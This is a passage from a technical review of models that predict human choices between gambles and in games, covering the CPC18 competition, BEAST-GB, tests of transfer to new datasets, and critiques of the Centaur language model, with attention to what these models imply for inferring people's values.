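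The winner had an ENO of 23.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth, with an ENO of 15.2. Leaving aside sampling noise in the observed averages, the winner's squared error was about a third lower than that entry's. The runner-up, a version of BEAST with no machine learning, had an ENO of 22.7, which was not statistically significantly different from the winner's. With 210 problems to learn from, leaving out theory therefore appears to reduce accuracy much more than leaving out machine learning, although a single entry is weak evidence about how well other methods without theory could perform.

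The winning team, which included Bourgin and Peterson, used gradient boosting. This method builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. The inputs were the basic description of each problem, simple comparisons such as the difference in average payoff, about a dozen features based on BEAST's mechanisms, and BEAST's own prediction. One of the features is the probability that one option pays more than the other, minus the probability that it pays less. For the choice between 3 for certain and an 80% chance of 4, this is 0.6 in the gamble's favour. *Psychological Forest* (Plonsky, Erev and colleagues, 2017) had introduced these features for a different tree-based method, and the organisers published that model as a baseline.

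Accuracy fell when Plonsky and colleagues removed either BEAST's prediction or the features based on its parts. They also replaced BEAST with other theories, this time predicting only choices made before feedback. A tree-based model given BEAST's predictions had an ENO of 16.8, compared with 7.6 for one given cumulative prospect theory's predictions. This comparison somewhat favours BEAST because its parameters came from a larger dataset.

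In the same analysis, cumulative prospect theory on its own had an ENO of 7.2 with Boltzmann noise but only 0.97 without it, which means the noiseless theory was about as useful as observing one person.

Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) argue in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* that BEAST won because prospect theory starts from the wrong assumptions, namely that people believe the stated odds and judge each gamble in isolation. BEAST's developers assume instead that people doubt the description and behave as if recalling how similar choices turned out. Erev helped develop BEAST and organise both competitions, and competitors had an obvious reason to build on a strong baseline whose code was public. Every hybrid entry in CPC18 used BEAST or a close variant, but this is therefore weaker evidence for BEAST than the direct comparison with prospect theory.

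### Two ways to join theory and data

The competition winner uses BEAST's prediction as an input to every forecast. Bourgin and colleagues use BEAST only as a starting point for their network, which they call a *cognitive model prior*. They pre-train it on BEAST's artificial answers and then train it on human choices, changing its weights in very small steps so that training does not erase what the network learned from BEAST before it has learned something better.

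With this method, nobody has to break the theory into useful features, which takes expertise and can be done in more than one way. The network's only inputs are the payoffs, probabilities and other details shown to participants. Standard machine learning methods trained only on the competition data predicted very poorly from these inputs alone. With the prior, the network had lower error than any previous model on both competition datasets. The prior also reduced error and sped up training on the much larger choices13k dataset.

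It is less clear whether theory still helps when data are plentiful. On choices13k, Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST by itself fell behind their best network as the training data grew. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the competition winner, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. So a theory can be a useful input to a learned model even when its own predictions are less accurate than those of the best networks.

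In CPC18, the winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. The trees mostly made modest corrections to them, so researchers can roughly explain the forecasts by saying that people respond mainly to the average payoff and to the chance of immediately regretting the choice.

### Predicting one person

All these scores measure how well models predict averages over many people, but an assistant usually serves one person at a time. A second track of CPC18 asked competitors to predict how 30 particular people would choose in five problems each. Competitors could study 625 choices that each person had made in 25 other problems. Twelve teams entered, and none beat a baseline that predicted each person would behave like the average participant. The winning entry closely resembled that baseline.

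Peterson and colleagues had slightly more success by starting from the mixture of theories and adjusting it to each participant. The adjusted model's mean squared error on that participant's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted in the same way. Neither result shows that people are all alike, since a few hundred noisy choices may reveal too little about how someone differs from the average. If so, a system that infers one person's values would have to base most of its bias model on other people.

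### Games against another player

Zhu and colleagues applied the same strategy to matrix games, where the best choice depends on what the opponent does. The standard theory predicts a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. The researchers measured each model by its *completeness*, which is its improvement over random guessing as a share of the improvement achieved by a flexible neural network. Nash equilibrium had a completeness of only 22%.

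A behavioural model with fixed parameters reached 82%. In this model, the player assumes that the opponent picks at random. The player then calculates the expected utility of each option with some risk aversion and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with the rationality coefficient written η instead of β.

Zhu and colleagues then used a neural network to set η for each game from its payoffs. In their most useful version, the player reasons one step further and expects the opponent to respond noisily to a player who picks at random. A second network sets how noisy the player expects the opponent to be. This model reached 96%, and letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised that only to 97%.

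The networks set only the parameters, so a reader can still see how the model works. The researchers related η to features of the games to find out what makes it fall. Players were noisier when the best choice took more steps of reasoning, when comparing the options involved harder trade-offs, and when the payoffs varied in certain ways. People also took somewhat longer over games that scored higher on a complexity index built from these features (correlation 0.21).

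This finding matters for reward inference, which often holds β fixed. Suppose one option is better by the same amount in a simple game and a complex one, but η is 1 in the simple game and 0.25 in the complex one. An observer who assumes η = 1 in both will conclude that the player cares only a quarter as much about the difference in the complex game.

In the fitted model, the average η was 9.3 for players' own choices but only 1.1 for the choices they expected from opponents. The opponents came from the same pool, so if the model describes their reasoning correctly, players seem to have badly underestimated each other.

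### Which departures are mistakes

Suppose someone turns down a gamble that would make money on average but could lose some. The mixture of theories may explain this with the utility function that gives losses extra weight. An assistant could read that as a real dislike of losing and respect it. Under BEAST, the person estimated the average correctly but an imagined loss then swayed them, which looks more like an error to correct. Seror's rules describe how the person decided, but not what they wanted. If Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan are right, the person doubted the stated odds. An assistant that knows the odds are accurate should then take the gamble, although the same doubt would be sensible if a salesman had stated the odds.

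Better forecasts are unlikely to show which of these readings is right. The mixture of theories and the rule model differ by only 0.0003 in mean squared error, and even a large difference would only show which model describes choices better, not whether the choices are good. The mixture also applies different utility functions to different problems, so an assistant would have to decide which of them, if either, expresses what the person cares about. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that turning their descriptive theory into a normative one would take further human work.

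The models predict choices from known payoffs, whereas an assistant has to infer from a person's choices what the options are worth to them. A researcher could try different values for, say, a quiet evening at home and keep those under which the model predicts what the person does. That would assume people weigh an evening at home as they weigh a stated sum in a lottery, but the experiments with gambles and matrix games tested only choices between stated sums.

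## Testing a fitted model on new people, problems and datasets

Researchers test whether a model of choice works beyond its training data by withholding some data and using the model to predict it. Withholding choices at random is a weak test. In CPC18, for example, participants chose 25 times between the two gambles in each problem they saw. If a researcher withheld a random fifth of the choices, the training data would still contain about 20 of each person's 25 choices on a problem, and a model that merely repeated them would do well. Harder tests withhold all the data from some people, problems, datasets or kinds of task.

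| Test | What the researcher withholds | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New people | Every choice by some participants | Whether people from another population choose in the same way |
| New problems of the same kind | Every choice on some problems | Whether the model works outside the range of those problems |
| A new dataset | A whole experiment, with its participants, problems and procedure | Whether the next experiment will be as similar |
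| A new kind of task | Every task of one kind | Whether the model works for everyday decisions |

All four tests measure how well a model predicts people's decisions. A model could pass them all and still recover the wrong reward function, so testing whether it has learned people's values needs a different design.

### New people and new problems

Plonsky and colleagues withheld people and problems together, using a collection of 15 experiments in which people chose between gambles with at most two outcomes each and received no feedback. They predicted how often new participants would choose each gamble in new problems, and scored each model by its completeness. Their ceiling was a perfect model, one that predicts exactly how often the whole population would choose each gamble and errs only because the number of participants is small. Zhu and colleagues used a flexible neural network as the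 ceiling, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. BEAST-GB, the model that won CPC18, reached 94.8%. The best of 53 existing behavioural models, a version of cumulative prospect theory, reached 93.8%.

The original BEAST theory, with its parameters unchanged, reached only 36%, compared with 88.9% on CPC18 and 65.8% on choices13k. One reason is that BEAST assumes people respond strongly to differences in average payoff, and in many of these 15 experiments they responded very little. Prospect theory did well here but had been far less useful than BEAST on CPC18, so a ranking of theories on one collection of problems can reverse on another.

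The largest test on new problems of the same kind uses choices13k. BEAST-GB had a mean squared error of 0.0111 after training on 176 problems, while the context-dependent network of Peterson and colleagues needed about 9,000 to reach 0.0113. With all the training data, BEAST-GB's error fell to 0.0084. Removing BEAST's prediction from the inputs then made no significant difference, but also removing the features based on BEAST's mechanisms raised the error to 0.0092. Theory was therefore still useful with thousands of training problems, though much less than with a few hundred.

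A set of withheld problems becomes less useful as a test if researchers reuse it. If they try twenty versions of a model on the same problems and report the best one, part of its success is luck. Plonsky and colleagues raise this concern about their own earlier work and that of Peterson and colleagues. The organisers of CPC18 avoided this by collecting the test data after announcing the competition.

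### Measuring the cost of moving to a new dataset

A model's error usually rises when a researcher applies it to another dataset, but the model may not be the cause. The new dataset may have fewer participants per problem, or participants who disagree more, and either would increase every model's error. A group of economists has proposed three measures that help separate these causes. They call each setting with its own data, such as one experiment or one group of participants, a domain.

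- *Transfer error* is the model's error in a new domain after fitting in another one.
- *Normalised transfer error* divides this by the lowest error that any of the models under comparison achieves when refitted to the new domain.
- *Transfer deterioration* divides it by the error that the same model achieves when refitted to the new domain.

Suppose a model fitted elsewhere has a transfer error of 3.0 in a new domain. Refitting it there reduces the error to 2.0, and the best refitted model of any kind has an error of 1.5. The normalised transfer error is 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0, which shows how far the model is from the best available predictions. The transfer deterioration is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5, which shows how much a researcher would gain by collecting new data and refitting the same model. A model that always predicts an even split has a deterioration of 1, because refitting changes nothing, but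 its transfer error may be large.

Both ratios make transfer look slightly worse than it is. Their denominators use the errors of models that were refitted and tested on the same data, and those errors are lower than they would be on new data.

### Forecasting the error in the next domain

A researcher with data from several domains can estimate how large the error in the next one might be. With 44 domains, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to fit a model in one domain and test it in another. Sorting the resulting errors and cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves a forecast interval. If the researcher fits the model in one of these domains, chosen at random, and then tests it in a new domain, the probability that the error falls inside the interval is at least

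2 × 0.95 × (44 − 1) / (44 + 1) − 1 ≈ 0.81

The guarantee is below 90% because none of the 1,892 errors involves the new domain. It holds even if the model is wrong, but it assumes that the new domain comes from the same source as the others, as if all 45 were random draws from one large pool.

This assumption is easy to violate. When the economists applied the method, 30 of their 44 domains came from a single study that asked nearly the same questions in 30 countries, so their interval mostly describes moving a model between domains like these. They reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with each of their 14 source papers as one domain, but with so few domains the same cut-offs guarantee a probability of just 65%.

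The method can allow for some difference between the old domains and the new one. Suppose any kind of dataset could be between half and twice as likely to come next as it was among the first 44. If the researcher adjusts the upper limit for this, the error has at least an 85% chance of staying below it, compared with 91% when all the domains come from the same pool. With a factor of five instead of two, the guarantee falls to 59%. The users of an AI assistant could easily differ from experimental participants by more than that, and nobody would know the factor in advance.

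### Why economic theories transferred better than a random forest

The economists used data on the sure sums that people said they would accept in place of a gamble. They compared expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory with two standard machine learning methods: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives more weight to answers about similar gambles.

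When the models were trained and tested within the same group of participants, both machine learning methods had lower errors than either theory in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was only 6% higher than the forest's, so this test alone would have given a researcher only a slight reason to choose the forest.

The order reversed between groups. The 81% interval for normalised transfer error, which is a model's error divided by that of the best refitted model, ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

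The difference between prospect theory and the forest almost disappeared when the economists used only the 30 countries from the single study, where nearly all the groups had answered questions about the same 27 gambles. The intervals for transfer error were then indistinguishable. The two models therefore performed about equally well when only the people changed, but the forest did badly when the gambles changed too, which is covariate shift. This suggests that the main reason for the forest's poor transfer was not that its flexibility let it learn quirks of one group that other groups did not share.

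For example, suppose people in one group say that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3 to them. Expected utility theory can fit this with a utility of about x^0.58 for $x, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for every gamble. If a second group says that the same gamble is worth $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now suppose a third group says that a gamble paying $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise is worth $11. The fitted utility curve predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3, although the gamble cannot pay less than $10. The theory's prediction is closer because the theory specifies how the values of different gambles are related, which the tree does not.

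The economists could predict much of the difference between the two models from the gambles, without using anyone's answers. In three groups, every gamble offered the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. After training on one of these groups, the forest's transfer error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other group. Researchers can therefore get some warning of poor transfer by checking whether the training problems cover the range of the new ones. Training on three groups at a time narrowed the gap between the models.

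When the economists tuned the machine learning methods to predict withheld answers from the same group as accurately as possible, the methods transferred less well to other groups than they did with the software's default settings.

These results are for methods that started with only the prizes and the probability, so they do not show that machine learning transfers badly when its inputs include psychological theory.

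### From the laboratory to the internet

Thomas and colleagues tested several such models on the laboratory choices of CPC15 and the online choices of choices13k. The table shows mean squared error, multiplied by 100, on withheld problems. The neural network, from Bourgin and colleagues, was first trained on BEAST's artificial answers. The random forest used features based on psychological findings.

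| Model | Fitted to laboratory, tested on laboratory | Fitted to laboratory, tested online | Fitted online, tested online | Fitted online, tested on laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 | – | – |
| Random forest with psychological features | 1.10 | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| Neural network | 0.53 | 2.77 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Laboratory network with guessing and noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 | – | – |

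In the laboratory, the network's error was half the forest's. Online, the network fitted to laboratory choices had the largest error in the table. Its squared error on withheld problems worsened by about 2.8, compared with 1.7 for the forest. This time the random forest transferred better than its rival, so the economists' result does not hold for forests in general. The forest may have benefited from its psychological features. It may also have matched the less extreme online choices better because averaging many trees pulls predictions towards the middle.

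The network's error rose much less on new problems when the participants came from the same universities. It was 0.64 on the test problems of CPC18, slightly above the 0.53 on CPC15. This suggests that the error rose to 2.77 mainly because the online participants chose differently.

The clearest differences were in problems where one gamble *dominates* the other, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount and sometimes a better one. For example, one gamble pays $96 with a probability of 90%, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%. The other pays $96 with 85%, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%. Someone who wants money should choose the first, whatever their attitude to risk. The share of participants who chose the better gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

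Thomas and colleagues then adjusted the laboratory network's predictions for guessing and extra noise. The adjustment uses two numbers, the fraction g of online participants who guessed and a factor f by which noise shrinks the log-odds of the others' choices:

P(online) = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × σ(f × log-odds in the laboratory)

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability. The best fit was g = 0.276 and f = 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, the formula predicts that 76% of online participants will choose it. The adjustment reduced the network's error on the online choices from 2.77 to 1.53. That was lower than the error of any other model fitted to the laboratory data, but higher than that of models trained on the online choices.

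This was closer to recalibration than to pure transfer, because the two numbers came from the online choices. Estimating two numbers should still need far less data than training a new network. The adjustment is also specific to the online participants. When the researchers applied it to the laboratory choices, the network's error rose from 0.53 to 1.43.

The adjustment matters even more for inferring values. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer a reward gap of 2.9 between two options from a 95% share, but only 1.2 from a 76% share. If the formula is right, the lower figure underestimates the gap by 60%.

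Finding the explanation took some knowledge of psychology. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in the difference between networks trained on the two datasets. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 49%, and adding psychological features raised it to 58%. SHAP, an automatic method for explaining neural networks, ranked the raw payoffs and probabilities as most important and did not directly reveal the pattern.

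### Transfer of the rule model

Seror tested transfer in the opposite direction, from choices13k to CPC18, with the model that mixes twelve simple rules. The rules themselves have no adjustable parameters. The data determine only how much weight each rule gets in each problem:

weight of rule f ∝ exp(a_f + b_f · z)

Here z is a list of twelve features of the problem, such as the difference between the two average payoffs, and a_f and b_f are fitted numbers, 143 in total. Suppose someone chooses between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, and only five rules have any weight. "Choose the better worst outcome" (weight 0.1) favours the sure $3. "Choose the better best outcome" (0.1) and "choose the better most likely outcome" (0.2) favour the gamble. The two inattentive rules, "always choose the first" and "always choose the second", have a weight of 0.3 each. The gamble appears second, so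 its predicted share is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, or 60%.

On choices13k, the rule model closes 97% of the gap in error between the learned utility curve and the mixture of theories. Seror calls this percentage the model's completeness. In the same paper, gradient-boosted trees that received summary statistics and the rules' recommendations had a lower error than the mixture (0.0096 compared with 0.0114). If completeness is measured against those trees instead of the mixture, the rule model's score is 83%.

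The test with scrambled data gives a score called *restrictiveness*, a model's training error on the scrambled choice shares divided by the error of a model that always predicts the average. The rule model scored about 1.0, while the mixture of theories scored about 0.2, which means it could fit about 80% of the meaningless variation.

To test transfer, Seror fixed every parameter at its value from choices13k and predicted choices in 180 problems from CPC18. The rule model's error was 0.0148, compared with 0.0173 for the context-dependent network and about 0.032 for the networks based on expected utility and prospect theory. The mixture of theories had an error of 0.0943, more than eight times its error on choices13k.

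The rule model transferred best of these, but the comparison did not include models from the laboratory. On their selection of CPC18's test problems, Thomas and colleagues found an error of 0.0076 for BEAST and 0.0064 for the network trained on CPC15. The selections differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the rule model's predictions still seem well short of the best achievable. One likely reason is that the model gives about half its weight to the two inattentive rules, a share estimated from online participants who were less careful than the laboratory students.

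### Was the mixture of theories moved correctly?

Seror concludes that much of the mixture's advantage on choices13k was specific to that dataset. But the result is so bad that a mistake in applying the model to the new data is at least as plausible an explanation.

The paper also gives a *Brier score* for each model, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and each individual choice, coded as 1 or 0. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The mixture of theories scored 0.2713, which is worse than that constant forecast, and the rule model scored 0.1952.

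For each problem, the Brier score is the squared error in the predicted share plus p(1 − p), where p is the observed share. The rule model's two scores imply that p(1 − p) averages about 0.18 in these problems. Always forecasting 50% would therefore give a squared error of about 0.07 in the predicted shares, which is also better than the mixture's 0.0943. Forecasts typically about 16 percentage points above or below 50%, in directions unrelated to what people chose, would score about the same as the mixture.

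Overfitting is a poor explanation for the mixture's high error on CPC18. A model that had mostly learned noise would also do badly on withheld problems from choices13k, but the mixture did best on those among the models that Seror also tested on CPC18. Flexibility doesn't explain the error either. Thomas and colleagues trained a context-dependent network on choices13k, and although it is less constrained than the mixture, it transferred far better, with an error of about 0.022 on CPC18. It would be strange if two models that predict the online choices about equally well differed so much on similar problems in a laboratory.

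A mismatch in the inputs could produce such a result, for instance if the payoffs were in a different order or on a different scale than in training. The mixture's predictions also need checking, because the software Seror used for it did not supply predictions for individual problems during cross-validation. The transfer test requires them, so he must have obtained them another way. Running the transfer code on problems from choices13k would settle much of the doubt. If the mixture's error there were close to 0.011, the code would be working and the failure on CPC18 would be real. Without that check, the 0.0943 is weak evidence against the mixture of theories, though the rule model's own result does not depend on that figure.

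### Predicting an experiment from other experiments

In a broader test, Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the 15 experiments in their collection and predicted the choices in the remaining one, none of whose participants appeared in the training data. They repeated this for each experiment in turn. BEAST-GB's average error was 0.0171, and its completeness was 85.3%. Completeness was 94.8% when the training data included other people and problems from the same experiments, so it fell by about ten percentage points on unfamiliar experiments. It also varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

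About 31% of the problems appeared in more than one experiment. For these, the researchers compared BEAST-GB with a simple baseline, which assumes that people in the new experiment will choose as people did when they faced the same problem elsewhere. BEAST-GB's error was 0.0123, 10% lower than the baseline's. None of the existing behavioural models did better than the baseline.

Sampling error helps explain this result. Suppose two experiments have 30 participants each, and everyone has the same 50% chance of choosing a gamble. The two observed shares will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone, while a model that predicted the true probability would be wrong by only about 9. BEAST-GB draws on many problems at once, which reduces some of this error. The result therefore shows that its predictions are less noisy than one small sample, not that they capture more about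 the new participants than other people's behaviour does. The training data also included these problems, so the 85.3% better indicates how the model would perform in an experiment with unfamiliar ones.

BEAST-GB did well on this collection even though BEAST's own predictions were poor. The rank correlation between BEAST's predictions and the observed shares was 0.82, so BEAST was fairly good at identifying which gambles would be more popular but wrong about how popular they would be. The machine learning part could correct the predicted shares while keeping their order, much as the two numbers for guessing and noise corrected the laboratory network.

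These figures come from a 2024 version of the paper. Plonsky and colleagues again report in the 2025 article that BEAST-GB generalises to unfamiliar experiments, and that it predicts choices in them better than behaviour observed in other experiments does. But all 15 experiments involved choices between simple gambles with stated odds, so the test covers new datasets but not new kinds of task.

People's biases can change with the kind of task. In preference reversal, a long-established finding, many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but name a higher price for the unlikely one when asked what each is worth. A model fitted to choices would mispredict the prices, even for the same people and gambles. Tests on new kinds of task are more common for Centaur, a language model trained on Psych-101.

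### Testing the inferred values

In a value test, the researcher must know the true reward function and hide it from the model. The researcher could do this in a three-stage experiment with coloured tokens.

1. Participants choose between gambles with cash prizes, and the researcher uses these choices to fit a model of the planner.
2. The participants learn how much cash each colour of token is worth and choose between gambles that pay in tokens. The model receives the gambles and the choices, but not the values of the tokens, which it has to infer.
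3. The model chooses on each participant's behalf between a token and a sum of money. Its score is the amount the participant receives, as a share of the most they could have received.

Suppose a blue token is worth $100, and a participant treats a 5% chance as if it were 13%, as in the earlier example. The participant will value a 5% chance of a blue token at about $13. An observer who assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly will infer that the token is worth about $260, while one who knows about the distortion will infer $100. Both predict that the participant will choose the gamble over $12 but not over $14, so further 5% gambles would not show which observer is right. But if the first observer has to choose between a blue token and $150 on the participant's behalf, it will choose the token, which costs the participant $50.

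The final choice involves no risk, so the researcher does not have to decide whether a dislike of risk is a value or a mistake. The test still assumes that participants want the money.

The same four steps of difficulty apply. The researcher can fit the planner to some participants and infer the token values from the choices of others, or use different gambles in the second stage. For a new kind of task, participants could earn the tokens in a game that requires planning. An assistant that takes every choice at face value should complete the same test, because a bias model is only worth using if it serves people better than this assistant does. The researcher should keep the prediction scores separate from the value scores, because in the simulations by Shah and colleagues, the network that predicted best after the walls moved had inferred almost worthless rewards.

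The economists' forecast intervals would work here too, since the method applies to any quantity calculated by fitting in one domain and testing in another. That quantity could be the money participants lose because of the model's choices, instead of prediction error. Suppose a researcher runs the token experiment in n settings and records the largest loss from fitting in one setting and testing in another. The loss in a new setting will be no larger than this with a probability of at least (n − 1) / (n + 1). With five settings, the guaranteed probability is only 67%, and reaching 95% takes 39 settings. The guarantee covers only new settings from the same pool as the others, which probably excludes a household where an assistant makes decisions about health or savings.

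## Language models trained on psychology experiments

A model that takes only payoffs and probabilities as input can predict choices between gambles, but not responses to a memory test or a moral dilemma. A language model can take any task described in words. Binz and colleagues used this to build Centaur, published in *Nature* in July 2025. They further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, the collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, to predict what each participant did next.

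### How Centaur is made

Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. It starts with the instructions and then gives, round by round, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and any feedback. The starting model was Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues froze all of these and added small trainable matrices, called *low-rank adapters*, to its layers. A layer that used to turn an input X into XW now computes

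Y = XW + α X L₁ L₂

W is the frozen matrix, α is a fixed scale, and L₁ and L₂ make up the adapter. L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000. Together, the adapters added 0.15% to the model's size, and training them took about five days on one graphics processor.

Training minimises

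loss = −Σ log P(choice | everything earlier in the transcript)

The sum covers only the participants' responses, so how well the model predicts the instructions or the feedback does not affect it. "Everything earlier" includes the participant's own previous choices, and much of the criticism of Centaur concerns how heavily it relies on them.

### From new participants to new domains

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, then on experiments progressively less like those in Psych-101. The table shows the average loss per response, where lower is better. A loss of 0.44 means the model typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, and a loss of 0.58 means 56%. Losses in different rows are not comparable, because some experiments offer more options than others.

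| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The first row covers established psychological models for each kind of task, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because it can pick up a participant's habits from the transcript, while each psychological model had one set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur's developers also tested it without the participant's earlier responses, in choices13k and in an experiment on delayed rewards, and there it only matched the psychological models.

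The new cover story changed the setting of a two-stage task from spaceships to magic carpets but kept its structure. The test of a changed structure used a game in which people learned about three options. Psych-101 includes similar games with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The psychological model used parameters from a two-option game and did little better than guessing, which would give a loss of 1.10. The logical reasoning questions came from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained nothing similar enough to fit a psychological model to. Centaur typically gave each response a probability of 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

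Six other experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, were also new to Centaur. It predicted people's choices significantly better than Llama did in five of them. The difference was not statistically significant in the sixth, which requires a long sequence of decisions and is the test closest to the multi-step planning that many reward inference methods have to model.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 to test how much size matters. Size made little difference for new participants in familiar experiments. The eight models they compared most closely had losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and with larger adapters a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models had losses from 0.788 to 1.033, and the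 larger models did clearly better. The strongest model without this training had a loss of 0.869 on these experiments, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat it, although all fourteen did on Psych-101. Most of what a small model learns from Psych-101 therefore seems to be specific to the kinds of experiment in it. The full-sized Centaur transfers better. In their 2026 study of how well language models predict people, Binz and colleagues found that it improved on its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in new tasks.

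### Good forecasts, poor simulations

In all these tests, Centaur predicts one response at a time and is then given the person's actual response. In an *open-loop simulation*, it plays the whole experiment with its own choices in the transcript instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues tried this with the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts and have either one or six free choices. Centaur scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. It also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. In another task, its simulated players varied in how far they planned ahead, much as real players do.

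*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable result with three tasks. In the first, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap payout rates after 50 rounds. The learner was a standard psychological model rather than a person. Centaur predicted its choices better than Llama did, but in open-loop simulation Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machine. Llama's simulations looked more like the learner's behaviour. In the horizon task, Centaur forecast human choices about as well as a psychological model did, but its simulated choices did not depend on the number of free choices as people's do. The third task, sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, was not in Psych-101, and Centaur did worse on it than the psychological model at both forecasting and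 simulation.

A model can forecast a person's choices well but simulate them badly, because each forecast starts from what the person has just done. Suppose someone uses the first machine for 53 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and uses the second for the remaining 47. A model that repeats the last choice with 99% probability will give the correct machine a 99% chance in every round except the one where the person switches. When the same model generates all the choices itself, it is as likely to leave a machine that is still paying as one that has stopped. If its current machine stops paying, there is a 90% chance that it will not have switched ten rounds later.

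The repetition model has no reward function. It resembles the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which would act the same way whatever the person wanted. Someone who judged the repetition model by its forecasts would still rate it highly.

The two groups' results for the horizon task are harder to reconcile. Binz and colleagues compared average scores and an estimate of how much each player explored, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often players chose the better machine in each round. Players can earn the same total by making different choices, which may explain part of the disagreement. It does not explain why one group found human-like exploration and the other did not.

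### Whether Centaur uses the task or only the person's habits

People's successive choices are often related. Someone who has alternated between two keys for twenty rounds will probably alternate again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over psychological models comes from such patterns. When Xie and Zhu removed the description of the task, Centaur still beat those models in some experiments, and when they removed the earlier choices, it did worse than those models in others.

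Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of keys pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. A model that followed this order would have predicted J throughout. Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices better than the psychological models did on all four tasks. With only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand the instructions.

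The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it appears, because the transcripts still contained the real choices of participants who had never received it. After a few rounds, a reader would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction and stop expecting J, so only Centaur's first few predictions can show whether the instruction affected it. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the four tasks do not refute the approach but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers had not answered the outlet's questions by publication.

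Oh and Gobet ran a much broader test, though on their own smaller models. They removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss)

Guessing among k options gives a loss of ln k, which is 0.69 for two options. If the loss is 0.44 with the full transcript and rises to 0.48 when the instructions are removed, then R is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44) = 0.84.

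| What the model receives | Share of advantage kept (R) |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| No instructions, and vague phrases instead of what people saw and what they earned | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices and a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

The models therefore depend mostly on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. Earlier choices alone are not enough on average, although they were in the experiments that Xie and Zhu examined. A model that lacked information could still score zero by guessing, so the negative scores mean that the unfamiliar wording also led the models to make confident mistakes. Some of the loss comes from these mistakes, so the figures overstate how much information the removed text had supplied.

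Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. This barely changed the model's predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and every round is independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer of money depends on the previous answer. This difference would be unexpected if the model had learned only to continue sequences.

### Prediction without a theory

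Bowers and colleagues make a more fundamental objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, arguing that predicting people successfully does not explain them and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. According to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that it would give reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories. They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

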